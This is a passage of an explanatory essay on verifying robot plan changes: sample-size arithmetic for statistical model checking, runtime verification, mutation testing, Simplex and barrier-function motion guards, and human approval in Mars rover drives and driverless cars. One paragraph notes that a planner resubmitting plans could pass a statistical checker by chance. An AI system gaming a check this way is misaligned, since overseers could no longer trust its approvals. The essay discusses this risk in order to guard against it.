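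The number of runs depends on two choices. One is the error *e*, the largest acceptable gap between the estimate and the true probability in the model. The other is *d*, the probability that the gap turns out larger than that. (In the formula, *d* is the chance that the estimate fails, not the chance that the robot does.) Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, puts the chance of a gap of *e* or more after *N* runs at no more than 2exp(−2*Ne*²). Setting this equal to *d* and solving for *N* gives

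*N* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

For an error of 0.01 and *d* = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the calculation is ln(40)/0.0002 = 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs.

| Error *e* | *d* | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but each further decimal place of precision multiplies the number of runs by a hundred. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the bay or how many people are in it, though a busier bay makes each run slower to simulate. The formula tends to overestimate the runs needed, and some tools use sharper methods that need fewer.

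That formula is the wrong one for rare accidents, though. If the estimated risk is zero with an error of 0.01, the robot could still drop a crate on one trip in 100, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million runs. Requiring a batch of runs with no failures takes far fewer. If a plan fails with probability *q*, the chance of *N* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*N*. For *q* = 0.001, this falls to 0.05 at *N* = 2,995. After about 3,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the plan fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If one run fails, the same claim takes about 4,700 runs in total. The engineer has to decide how to handle failures before testing starts, because running new batches until one has no failures would invalidate the claim.

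A planner that keeps resubmitting could do much the same thing by accident. A plan with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test. If the planner submits 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A checker that allows resubmission should therefore require more runs at each attempt, or limit the number of attempts.

Even a correct estimate of "less than 1 in 1,000" may not be good enough. A fleet that changed its plans 100 times a day, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would have a failure every ten days on average. That might be acceptable if each failure only delayed a crate, but hardly if it injured someone.

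The arithmetic also holds only if the runs are independent and the engineer chose the right distributions. If nobody in the twin moves faster than a walk, 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about a driver who sprints across the bay. Results can differ between the model and the real robot for many other reasons. Li and colleagues report one comparison in which programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials but only 62 of 80 real ones.

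### A recovery that never started

In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) used statistical model checking to find a fault in the control software of an assembly robot. The robot moves a block with its gripper and should start a recovery routine if the block falls. Their tool, also called AS2FM, translates a robot's behaviour tree and models of its other software and surroundings into a format that existing model checkers can read. The assembly robot's model consisted of 14 state machines and had no detailed physics. It was much less detailed than a digital twin, but the statistics work the same way for both.

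The requirement was

(*abort* → *t* < *t*_abort + *t*_timeout) U (*success* or *recovery*)

where *t* is the current time and U is the strong until operator. In words, the move must eventually succeed or the recovery must start, and if the robot aborts the move, the recovery must start within a time limit. With the error set to 0.01 and the confidence to 95%, the tool reported that the robot met this requirement with a probability of only 0.499.

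In the model, the block fell in half of all moves, so a robot that succeeded whenever the block stayed in the gripper, but never recovered when it fell, would have almost exactly this probability of success. Henkel and colleagues found from the recorded runs that the behaviour tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began, so a fall during the move could not trigger the recovery. They replaced an ordinary "sequence" node in the tree with a "reactive sequence", which repeats the check during the move, and the probability rose to 1.

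A yes-or-no check of the same model should also have rejected the original tree. The probability helps diagnose the problem, since 0.97 would have suggested a rare timing problem, whereas 0.499 suggests that the recovery never works. However, the final result of 1 is still an estimate. At these settings, the true failure rate could still be one run in 100, and Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that statistical model checking can miss rare cases.

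Engineers built the model, read the recorded runs and repaired the tree at design time, before the robot began operating. The check took less than a second on ordinary hardware, which is encouraging for use during operation, but speed is only one of the requirements. How checking time grows with larger models is a separate question.

To check a changed plan on a working robot, a program would have to start the model from the robot's current state, perhaps with the block already in the gripper and two seconds gone since an aborted move. It would also have to translate the new plan automatically. AS2FM can read a behaviour tree in the form that the robot uses, but engineers describe the individual actions by hand, so the program could handle a new arrangement of known actions but would have no model for an action that the robot had never used before. No engineer would be there to read the recorded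 runs, so somebody would have to decide in advance what probability is acceptable and which fallback the robot uses below it. The model would also need current figures. The 50% chance of a fall was written into the model, but on a real robot it would depend on the block and on how worn the gripper is.

### Updating the model while the robot works

Software engineers have worked on this last problem for well over a decade, calling it runtime quantitative verification. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu and colleagues, 2012) describes the method for software in general. The system keeps a probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings, updates the probabilities from live observations, and rechecks the requirements after each change. If the model no longer meets a requirement, the system can use the same check to compare the available alternatives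 and find one that does.

Suppose the bay has an automatic door, and past experience with it counts as 1 failure in 50 attempts. The detour uses the door twice, to enter and to leave, and the specification requires a probability of at least 0.9 that both attempts succeed. At a failure rate of 2%, that probability is 0.98² ≈ 0.96, so the plan passes. During the morning, the door fails in 3 of 10 attempts by other robots. A simple Bayesian update adds these counts to the old ones, giving 4 failures in 60 attempts, or 6.7%. The probability that both attempts succeed falls to 0.87, so the checker withdraws its approval, even though neither the plan nor the rule has changed.

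Calinescu and colleagues would call this a predicted violation, because the evidence came from other uses of the door before the robot reached it. If the decisive failure had happened during the robot's own detour, they would call the violation detected. Prediction is more valuable to a robot because it can still choose another route.

Their own example was a medical system that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm when necessary. One of its requirements limits the probability that an analysis is followed by a failed alarm, which they reduce to a short formula:

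*P* = (1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*

Here *x* is the probability that the alarm service fails and *y* the probability that the analysis service fails. The system works out the formula once and then only inserts new figures. With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.02, *P* is about 0.0012. If live data raise *x* to 0.03, *P* becomes 0.0035.

The formula also shows which figures need the most careful measurement. Near those starting values, an error of 0.01 in *x* changes *P* about a hundred times as much as the same error in *y*. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi later combined runtime verification with this kind of sensitivity analysis in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*. However, a formula prepared in advance remains valid only while the robot plan's steps stay the same. It can account for a worn gripper with a changed number, but a detour through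 the bay requires a new formula.

The early systems calculated their probabilities exactly. In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) instead used statistical model checking during operation, because exact calculation takes more computing resources than small devices have when the model has many states. They tested the method on a sensor network that monitors university buildings in Leuven. When conditions change, the system updates its models, simulates the possible configurations of the network and selects one that meets its goals. They also verified the adaptation loop itself before installing it, to establish, for example, that the loop eventually executes any plan it composes.

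A sensor network is a much easier case than a loading bay. ActivFORMS assumes that the surroundings change far more slowly than the system can adapt, that engineers can list the possible configurations, and that they know or can determine the distributions of the uncertain quantities. Weyns and Iftikhar exclude real-time systems and systems containing entities that pursue their own goals, but a moving robot has to meet real-time deadlines and work around people who have their own goals. I would therefore treat ActivFORMS as proof that a system can run this kind of rehearsal while it operates, but not as evidence that a warehouse robot can do so safely.

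In 2026, Arya and colleagues applied this line of research to robot plans with a check for robots that may slip. The check uses exact calculation instead of sampling. Live updating could supply the slip probabilities it needs, provided the robot has driven on the floor often enough to estimate them.

### Testing the tests

More runs make an estimate more precise without making the rehearsal a harder test of the plan. A twin that always places the crate in the middle of the tray could run 18,445 times without testing what happens when the crate slides. Designers therefore need a way to measure whether the test cases would expose a bad plan.

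*UAMTERS* applies mutation analysis to the image-recognition software of three robots, using damaged copies of the software called mutants. The method starts with images that the original software handles correctly, so any later failure must come from the damage. It then makes the mutants by randomly switching off parts of the neural network while the network processes an image. It switches off either individual units, at nine rates from 10% to 50%, or blocks of neighbouring units, in five sizes at each of those rates. The mutants imitate uncertainty in the network's image recognition.

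The traditional score is the share of mutants whose output clearly differs from the original's on at least one image. It was too coarse to separate three sets of test images for the face detector of TIAGo Pro, a mobile robot, because all three scored 1.000. *UAMTERS* adds scores that count objects, including the share of objects that the original found and the mutants missed. On this score, the three sets reached 0.499, 0.320 and 0.192. The highest-scoring set contained images with one to three faces, and the lowest-scoring set contained images with ten or more.

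The results for a laptop-dismantling robot matter more for safety checks. Its software has to find screws, and the researchers had one set of 25 images in normal light and another of 125 images that were too dark or too bright. In normal light, the score for missed objects was 0.000, which means the damaged networks still found practically every screw. A developer who used only those images would have no warning that the software was deteriorating. The badly lit images did reveal missed screws, although the object score was still only 0.006. By the traditional measure, the score for missed screws was 0.000 in normal light and 1.000 in bad light, but that comparison favours the larger set, because a single revealing image is enough to catch a mutant and the larger set had five times as many chances.

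*UAMTERS* evaluates tests of image recognition, not rehearsals of whole plans, and leaves its use on working robots to future work. The same idea could apply to the loading bay. An engineer could make damaged copies of an acceptable detour: one with the scan removed, another with the speed doubled at the door, and a third with no stop when somebody steps out. The share of these copies that the rehearsal rejects would measure the rehearsal's quality. For the assembly robot, an engineer could make a damaged copy by putting the ordinary sequence node back into the repaired behaviour tree. If the block never fell in the rehearsal, both trees would pass every run.

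## Guarding the robot's motion whatever the plan says

A rule check and a rehearsal both try to establish that a changed plan is acceptable before the robot acts on it. Engineers who favour a motion guard would instead prove that the robot's speed and clearance stay within safe limits, without having to prove the plan itself. A warehouse robot can hurt people in only a few ways, however often its plan changes: it can hit them, crush them or drop something on them. A small trusted program that enforces the limits can prevent much of this, whether the robot is following the old aisle, the detour or a route that makes no sense.

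The case is strongest for learned controllers that never write a plan down. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands, so an automaton like the one for the bay rule has no list of actions to read. A guard needs only the next command and the current measurements. It can therefore react to a worker who walks into the bay after the robot has set off. (The trustworthiness checker in the RoboSAPIENS design also sits at the robot's controls, but it supplements a check of the plan and doesn't replace it.)

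### A simple controller in reserve

Many guards follow the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. A complex controller runs the robot in normal operation. It can be of any kind, such as the neural network that steers a robot along its path in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). The fallback is a safety controller simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module determines which of them controls the motors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

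The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states for this. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the robot in recoverable states from then on. If a robot is half a metre from the edge of a loading dock and driving fast towards it, its state is admissible because it hasn't fallen off, but may no longer be recoverable.

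A common switching rule shrinks the recoverable set by the farthest the robot could move before the next check. Suppose engineers have verified that the safety controller can always stop the robot before the dock's edge from 2 m away. If the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s and the decision module runs ten times a second, the robot can get at most 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m closer between checks. The module therefore switches at 2.15 m, so the safety controller takes over with at least 2 m left, whatever the complex controller commands in the last tenth of a second.

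The module can hand control back once the robot has recovered. If it did so at the same 2.15 m, the robot might jerk as control switched back and forth between the two controllers, so a sensible designer would require a larger distance, perhaps 3 m, before handing control back.

This argument doesn't depend on the plan, so the guarantee holds however the plan changes. It does depend on the 2 m figure, which might be right for a dry floor but wrong for a wet one. If the engineers choose 4 m to be sure, the robot will keep stopping where it could have worked safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise the recoverable region still constrains the switching logic. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the safety controller and decision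 module to execute in every control cycle, so an operating system crash could remove it. One remedy, which *S3A* describes, is to put both on a separate chip.

### SOTER and the aircraft standard

Early Simplex designs put one guard around one controller, but a robot's software has many parts that nobody can fully verify. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language and framework for guarding each of these parts separately. The programmer declares a module with an uncertified controller, a certified one and a safety specification that the pair must satisfy. If the module meets the framework's conditions for being well formed, it provably always satisfies the specification. The paper's case study is a drone surveillance system. In the warehouse, one module could protect the software that picks the route and another the software that drives the wheels. *SOTER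 on ROS* (2020) brought the framework to the Robot Operating System, and its designers planned to support more robots, planning tools and simulators. SOTER is a research framework, not a standard that a customer or regulator could ask a manufacturer to meet.

Aviation does have such a document. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, sets out an architecture for run-time assurance. The untrusted part is called the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the monitor triggers it. The standard distinguishes predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole guard. In the dock example, the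 bound is the edge and the threshold is 2.15 m.

The standard also defines the guard's coverage as the conditions under which both the monitor and a recovery function work. If a warehouse guard can detect people on a ramp but cannot stop the robot there, its coverage does not include the ramp.

The standard's worked examples include automatic ground-collision avoidance and an autopilot that uses machine learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the recovery function in Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system, as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. A person can also act as the recovery function.

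The 2021 edition's most useful provision for plan changes allows a manufacturer to upgrade the complex function after initial certification with as little change to the approval as possible. If the evidence of safety rests on the monitor, switch and recovery function, most of it still applies when the planner is replaced. The same would not be true of a new body or a heavier load, since either could change what the recovery function can do.

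ASTM first approved the practice in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, described the revision while it was under way, when the title still covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general, although ASTM states in the text that it had unmanned aircraft in mind. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the 2021 edition as current. The practice covers building and testing a guard, and complying with it does not by itself certify an aircraft. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

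### A verified stop after every stretch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes two approaches to the fallback. One requires extensive verification of the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other makes no assumptions about the safety of the backup controller. Fail-safe motion planning is close to the second, because it verifies a specific stop for each stretch of motion while the robot is working.

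Suppose the robot is driving stretch 1 and has a verified stop that it can begin at the end of that stretch. The planner proposes stretch 2. The checker adds a stop to the end of it and tests the two together. If both are safe, the checker releases stretch 2, and the robot drives on with a new verified stop. If the test fails or takes too long, the robot carries out its existing stop at the end of stretch 1. As long as the robot starts from a safe standstill, it never moves without a verified way to stop. The planner can change the route any number of times, because the checker tests each new stretch before the robot drives it.

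To test a stretch, the checker calculates where other people and vehicles could be at each moment. If a worker moves at no more than 2 m/s, she will be within 1 m of her present position after half a second and within 2 m after a second. These growing circles are her reachable sets. The stretch passes only if the robot's outline never overlaps the circle for the same moment. The checker needs a correct top speed for her, but it doesn't need to predict what she will do. It also has to allow for somebody stepping out from behind a lorry. Because these assumptions are pessimistic, there may be no acceptable stretch for a robot in a busy bay if the checker lets every circle grow for five seconds. Short stretches help because the circles are still small by the time the robot has stopped.

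*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* uses the same kind of calculation inside a Simplex guard for a vehicle. When the vehicle's reachable set intersects an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set, the guard hands control to a safety controller built to avoid collisions.

Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff applied fail-safe planning to self-driving cars in a 2020 article in Nature Machine Intelligence. They assumed that other road users might do anything that traffic rules allow, and tested the method on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. In one test they paired it with a planner that ignored other road users, and the car still executed only safe trajectories. This test illustrates the case for a motion guard especially clearly because the proposed plans were so poor. The method guarantees that the car will not cause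 an accident, but somebody who breaks the traffic rules could still drive into it.

Jakob Thumm and Althoff extended the approach to robot arms near people in 2022. Their guard stops the arm before a person can come within its range, even while a learned controller is still being trained. They tested it in simulation using motion-capture recordings, so the simulated people could not react to the arm. Stopping also protects people less well from an arm than from a car, because a stationary arm holding a blade can still cut someone who brushes past.

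### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function guards the robot more gently. It may adjust every command a little and leave the original controller in charge. The engineer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot driving straight at a person who is standing still, with a required clearance of 0.5 m, a natural choice is

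*h* = *d* − 0.5 m

where *d* is the distance between them. The guard then limits how fast *h* may fall. In the form that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *VLSA*, the rate of change of *h* must be at least −α(*h*), where α is a function that grows with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. With the simplest choice, α(*h*) = *ah*, and a robot that approaches at speed *v*, so that *h* falls at the rate *v*, the condition becomes

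*v* ≤ *ah*

If *a* = 1 per second and the robot is 1.5 m from the person, *h* is 1 m and the robot may move at no more than 1 m/s.

| Distance *d* | Clearance left *h* | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always drives at the limit slows down as it approaches the boundary and, in theory, never reaches it. Starting from 1.5 m, it has 0.37 m of clearance after one second and 0.05 m after three. The guard selects the allowed command closest to the one requested. At 1.5 m, a request for 1.6 m/s becomes 1 m/s, and a request for 0.7 m/s goes through unchanged.

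The larger the constant *a*, the later the guard intervenes. With *a* = 10, the value Hu and colleagues chose for a tabletop arm, the arm could approach an obstacle at 1 m/s with 10 cm of clearance. The guard works in steps, so at 20 updates a second, any *a* above 20 would let the robot cross the boundary between updates.

If the person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the rule becomes *v* ≤ *ah* − *w*. If the person is 1.5 m away and approaching at 1.2 m/s, the highest allowed speed is −0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If there is a wall behind the robot, it has no allowed command. The simple rule also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so for a loaded robot the engineer has to include the braking distance in *h*.

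### Barriers on learned robots

Hu and colleagues put a barrier of this kind, called AEGIS, on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. A second AI model identifies the object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. AEGIS then encloses that object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and keeps the ellipsoids apart. They tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes, 50 in each of 32 scenes, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

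The guard raised the share of episodes in which the arm avoided collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unguarded arm kept knocking things over in front of the object it had to pick up. In the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, after which the model may behave erratically.

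A theorem in AEGIS guarantees that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the guard has found the right obstacle and the ellipsoid completely encloses it. Collisions still occurred in almost a third of episodes. Sometimes the second model picked the wrong object or the software misjudged where it was. The software also discards the outermost 20% of the measured points before fitting the ellipsoid, to remove stray readings, and this can cut off part of the real object. The rest of the arm has no guard, so the elbow can hit an obstacle that the gripper avoids.

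AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a guard called KNOWS that updates the obstacles' positions at every step. They tested it with obstacles that moved during the task and compared it with a guard that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. Each row below averages the results of four sets of tasks.

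| Guard on π0.5, moving obstacles | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Obstacle located once | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Obstacles updated at every step (KNOWS) | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

A guard using an outdated view of the scene was barely better than no guard. Even with KNOWS, more than a quarter of episodes had a collision. Park and colleagues attribute these collisions to perception errors and the unguarded parts of the arm. They describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate, because they relaxed the condition that would prove the ellipsoids separate. KNOWS took 49.3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond budget on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. Solving for the safe command took only 11.4 milliseconds, and much of the rest was spent finding the objects.

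Temporal logic can guard a learned robot too. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from driving records, such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles, and wrote them in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities. Their guard looks five steps ahead for each action the driver model could take. If a pedestrian or vehicle is nearby and the model's choice would break a rule, the guard substitutes the action that keeps the rules by the widest margin. On a simulated driving benchmark, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7, while the overall driving score rose slightly.

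The counts are small, but a second test used 1,839 paired episodes of indoor navigation among people, with rules taken from recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another, and task success changed by no more than 1.1 percentage points. The rules are far from complete, since they flagged only about 52% of the human contacts recorded without the guard.

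### A safe motion in the wrong place

The main objection to all these guards is that a robot can do harm without moving dangerously. If the nuclear-store rover of Ferrando and colleagues drives to another inspection point after a high radiation reading, instead of turning back, its speed and clearance may be safe the whole way. A guard that checks only the present state and the next command would miss this fault, because the fault is in the order of events and the guard has no record of the reading. It would also miss a warehouse robot entering an empty bay at walking pace without scanning it first.

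A motion guard also can't detect that the robot has chosen the wrong object, because the robot can lift the neighbouring crate, full of somebody else's medicine, as smoothly as the right one. In KNOWS, a mistaken choice could also weaken the guard. An arm has to touch the object it picks up, so KNOWS reads the intended target from the policy's internal signals and removes it from the list of obstacles. If the policy reaches for a glass vase instead of a bowl, the guard may stop protecting the vase. Park and colleagues limit this risk by treating everything as an obstacle when the signal is unclear, but a clear signal can still indicate the wrong object.

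A robot parked across an emergency exit satisfies every barrier in this section, since it is stationary and touches nobody. The guard may well have stopped it there, because stopping is the usual fallback. Taheri and colleagues include keeping pathways and exits clear among their general safety principles for plans. They also point out that a motion filter such as AEGIS corrects the current action but does not revise a multi-step plan.

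Defenders of the guard answer that it was meant to enforce only physical limits, and that a plan check above it should handle rules about order, objects and places. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs of this sort, in which a fast loop corrects the motion while a slower one, running about once a second, monitors the task and translates instructions into formal rules. The division makes sense because the two checks need different information. The bay rule depends on what the robot has already done, which the automaton tracks, while a safe distance depends on where people are now.

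Nukapotula and colleagues built a system with both layers. It uses VAL, the plan validator, to check the list of actions, and it checks each stretch of the route against temporal-logic rules before the robot drives it. In five simulated factory deliveries among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot completed every route but collided once, when the system couldn't find an acceptable new plan in a dense crowd within its search budget. A plan check above the guard therefore doesn't guarantee a safe plan to switch to. On a real robot in an office, the researchers used a simpler distance monitor with a limit of 1 m. It triggered 28 times in six complete runs, and the closest approach was 0.975 m. The robot touched nobody, but the monitor reacted only after the robot had crossed the limit. Under ASTM's standard, the monitor would act at an earlier threshold so that the robot never reaches the limit.

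The reply is convincing, but it narrows the original claim. A plan may go unproved against collisions that the guard covers and still need a check for everything else. Some rules also involve both the plan check and the guard. "Never stop in front of the exit" is a rule about a place, which would normally fall to the plan check, but the guard can break it with an emergency stop that was not in any plan. The engineer could give the guard a second fallback that clears the exit before stopping, since ASTM's architecture allows several recovery functions and has the monitor choose between them. But a fallback that keeps driving is harder to verify than one that brakes, particularly if the robot is at the exit because people are running towards it.

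## Having a person approve each change

Some engineers want a person to approve every significant plan change before the robot acts on it, because the right decision can depend on facts the robot's sensors don't measure. If a robot has stopped in front of a fire exit during an alarm, for example, a shift supervisor may know whether the alarm is a drill and whether there is another way out, which both affect whether the robot should stay there or drive on.

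A person understands what a job is for, and can notice when a plan makes no sense even though it breaks no rule. If the 40 kg crate holds medicine for a patient who is waiting, the detour through the loading bay may be worth some risk. If it holds packing foam, the robot should wait for somebody to move the pallet. Nobody can write rules for every such case, and a simulation scores only what its designers thought to include. A person, unlike a checker, can also answer for the result. After an accident, the supervisor who approved the detour can explain why, and her employer can retrain her or take the job away from her.

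At Nav2's default rate of one new route a second, a supervisor would have 28,800 routes to approve in an eight-hour shift. The approval process therefore needs a way to select the significant changes, and the supervisor needs enough time and information to judge them.

### Two drives on Mars

Conditions for human approval are nearly ideal with a Mars rover. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so nobody can steer the rover live. Instead, for 28 years, human drivers have studied the terrain, sketched a route and sent it to the rover. The route consists of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, and the rover takes up new instructions at each one.

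A generative AI model chose the waypoints for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, led the work and used Anthropic's Claude models. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the procedure. The model analysed high-resolution images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m in two and a half hours on the second. NASA's map of the second drive shows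 that the rover's actual track closely follows the planned one.

JPL's account mentions no changes to the model's route, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes one. The model had built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. The engineers reviewed the result and found it needed only minor changes. Ground-level pictures gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than the model had. Anthropic has an interest in calling the changes minor, and nobody knows how the rover would have fared on the original route. But sand can end a mission, as it did for the Spirit rover, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

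According to Anthropic, the model did not have the ground-level pictures. JPL writes that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, which seems to conflict with this unless JPL meant only the orbital images. If Anthropic is right, the drivers could improve the route because they had information that the model lacked. With only the orbital images, they would have had to interpret them better than the model did.

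The drivers also left many decisions to the rover. Its AutoNav software steers around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the rover considered from moment to moment on 10 December. The drivers use this record to understand why the rover chose one path over the others. Even in this careful operation, people approved the waypoints in advance and looked at the detailed path afterwards.

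The engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. That saving depends on reviewing a route much faster than someone could draw it by hand, which gives a busy team a reason to rush the review. Two successful drives show that such a review can work when the robot can safely wait, but they cannot show how often it would catch a dangerous route. A robot blocking a warehouse aisle often cannot safely wait.

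### Who has the last word in a driverless car

Companies that run driverless cars also keep people on call, but these people have seconds rather than hours to respond. In remote assistance, a person somewhere else gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. In the typical exchange Motional described, the car comes to a safe stop and sends the agent an account of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo replied that the average time between request and advice is "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves most of its questions before the agent answers. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars.

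At six of the seven companies, the vehicle always makes the final decision on whether to follow a person's suggestion. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can do so safely. May Mobility's cars can reject, adjust or delay what an agent suggests. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Tesla gives its operators more control. They may change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves if it is moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over. While they drive, the car must stay below an enforced limit of 10 mph.

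On Mars, the software proposes a plan and people approve it, whereas in most driverless cars the software decides whether to follow a person's suggestion. This check protects passengers from a careless or outdated suggestion if the car can detect the problem, but it offers much less protection when the car has requested help because it cannot resolve the situation itself.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident involving a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. After three other cars drove past the bus, the Waymo car sent an agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school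 bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The car had correctly stopped, but it set off again after a human agent gave it a wrong answer. The car formally had the final decision throughout, but the agent's answer seems to have determined what it did, because it had no better information to justify overruling the agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The report also criticises Waymo for employing agents in the Philippines, but this agent was in the United States.

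The incident does not prove that the car would be safer without the agent, because the software evidently made mistakes around school buses too. The school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the US road safety regulator has since questioned whether that recall worked. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the industry should stop insisting that the agents don't drive and show that car and agent together are acceptably safe. Outsiders cannot currently test this because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their agents intervene.

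### How a robot can decide when to ask

A robot that asks about everything will overwhelm its supervisor. One that asks only when its planner reports low confidence depends on figures that may be unreliable, since a language model can assign 90% confidence to actions that are right only half the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, which corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set the threshold for asking.

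First, the engineers collect situations in which they know the right action. For each one, the planner rates a list of possible actions, and the engineers record how little confidence it had in the right one:

*score* = 1 − (confidence in the right action)

A score of 0.1 means that the planner was nearly sure of the right action, and a score of 0.9 that it nearly dismissed it. The engineers then sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose an error allowance ε. For *N* cases, the cut-off *q* is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 cases and an allowance of 15%, that is

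401 × 0.85 = 340.85

so *q* is the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.78. During operation, every action in which the planner has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 then goes into a set of plausible actions. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

| Possible action | Confidence in the first case | Confidence in the second case |
|---|---|---|
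| Wait at the junction | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Cross the loading bay | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Take the north aisle | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Leave the crate here | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Result | two actions pass, so the robot asks | one action passes, so the robot acts |

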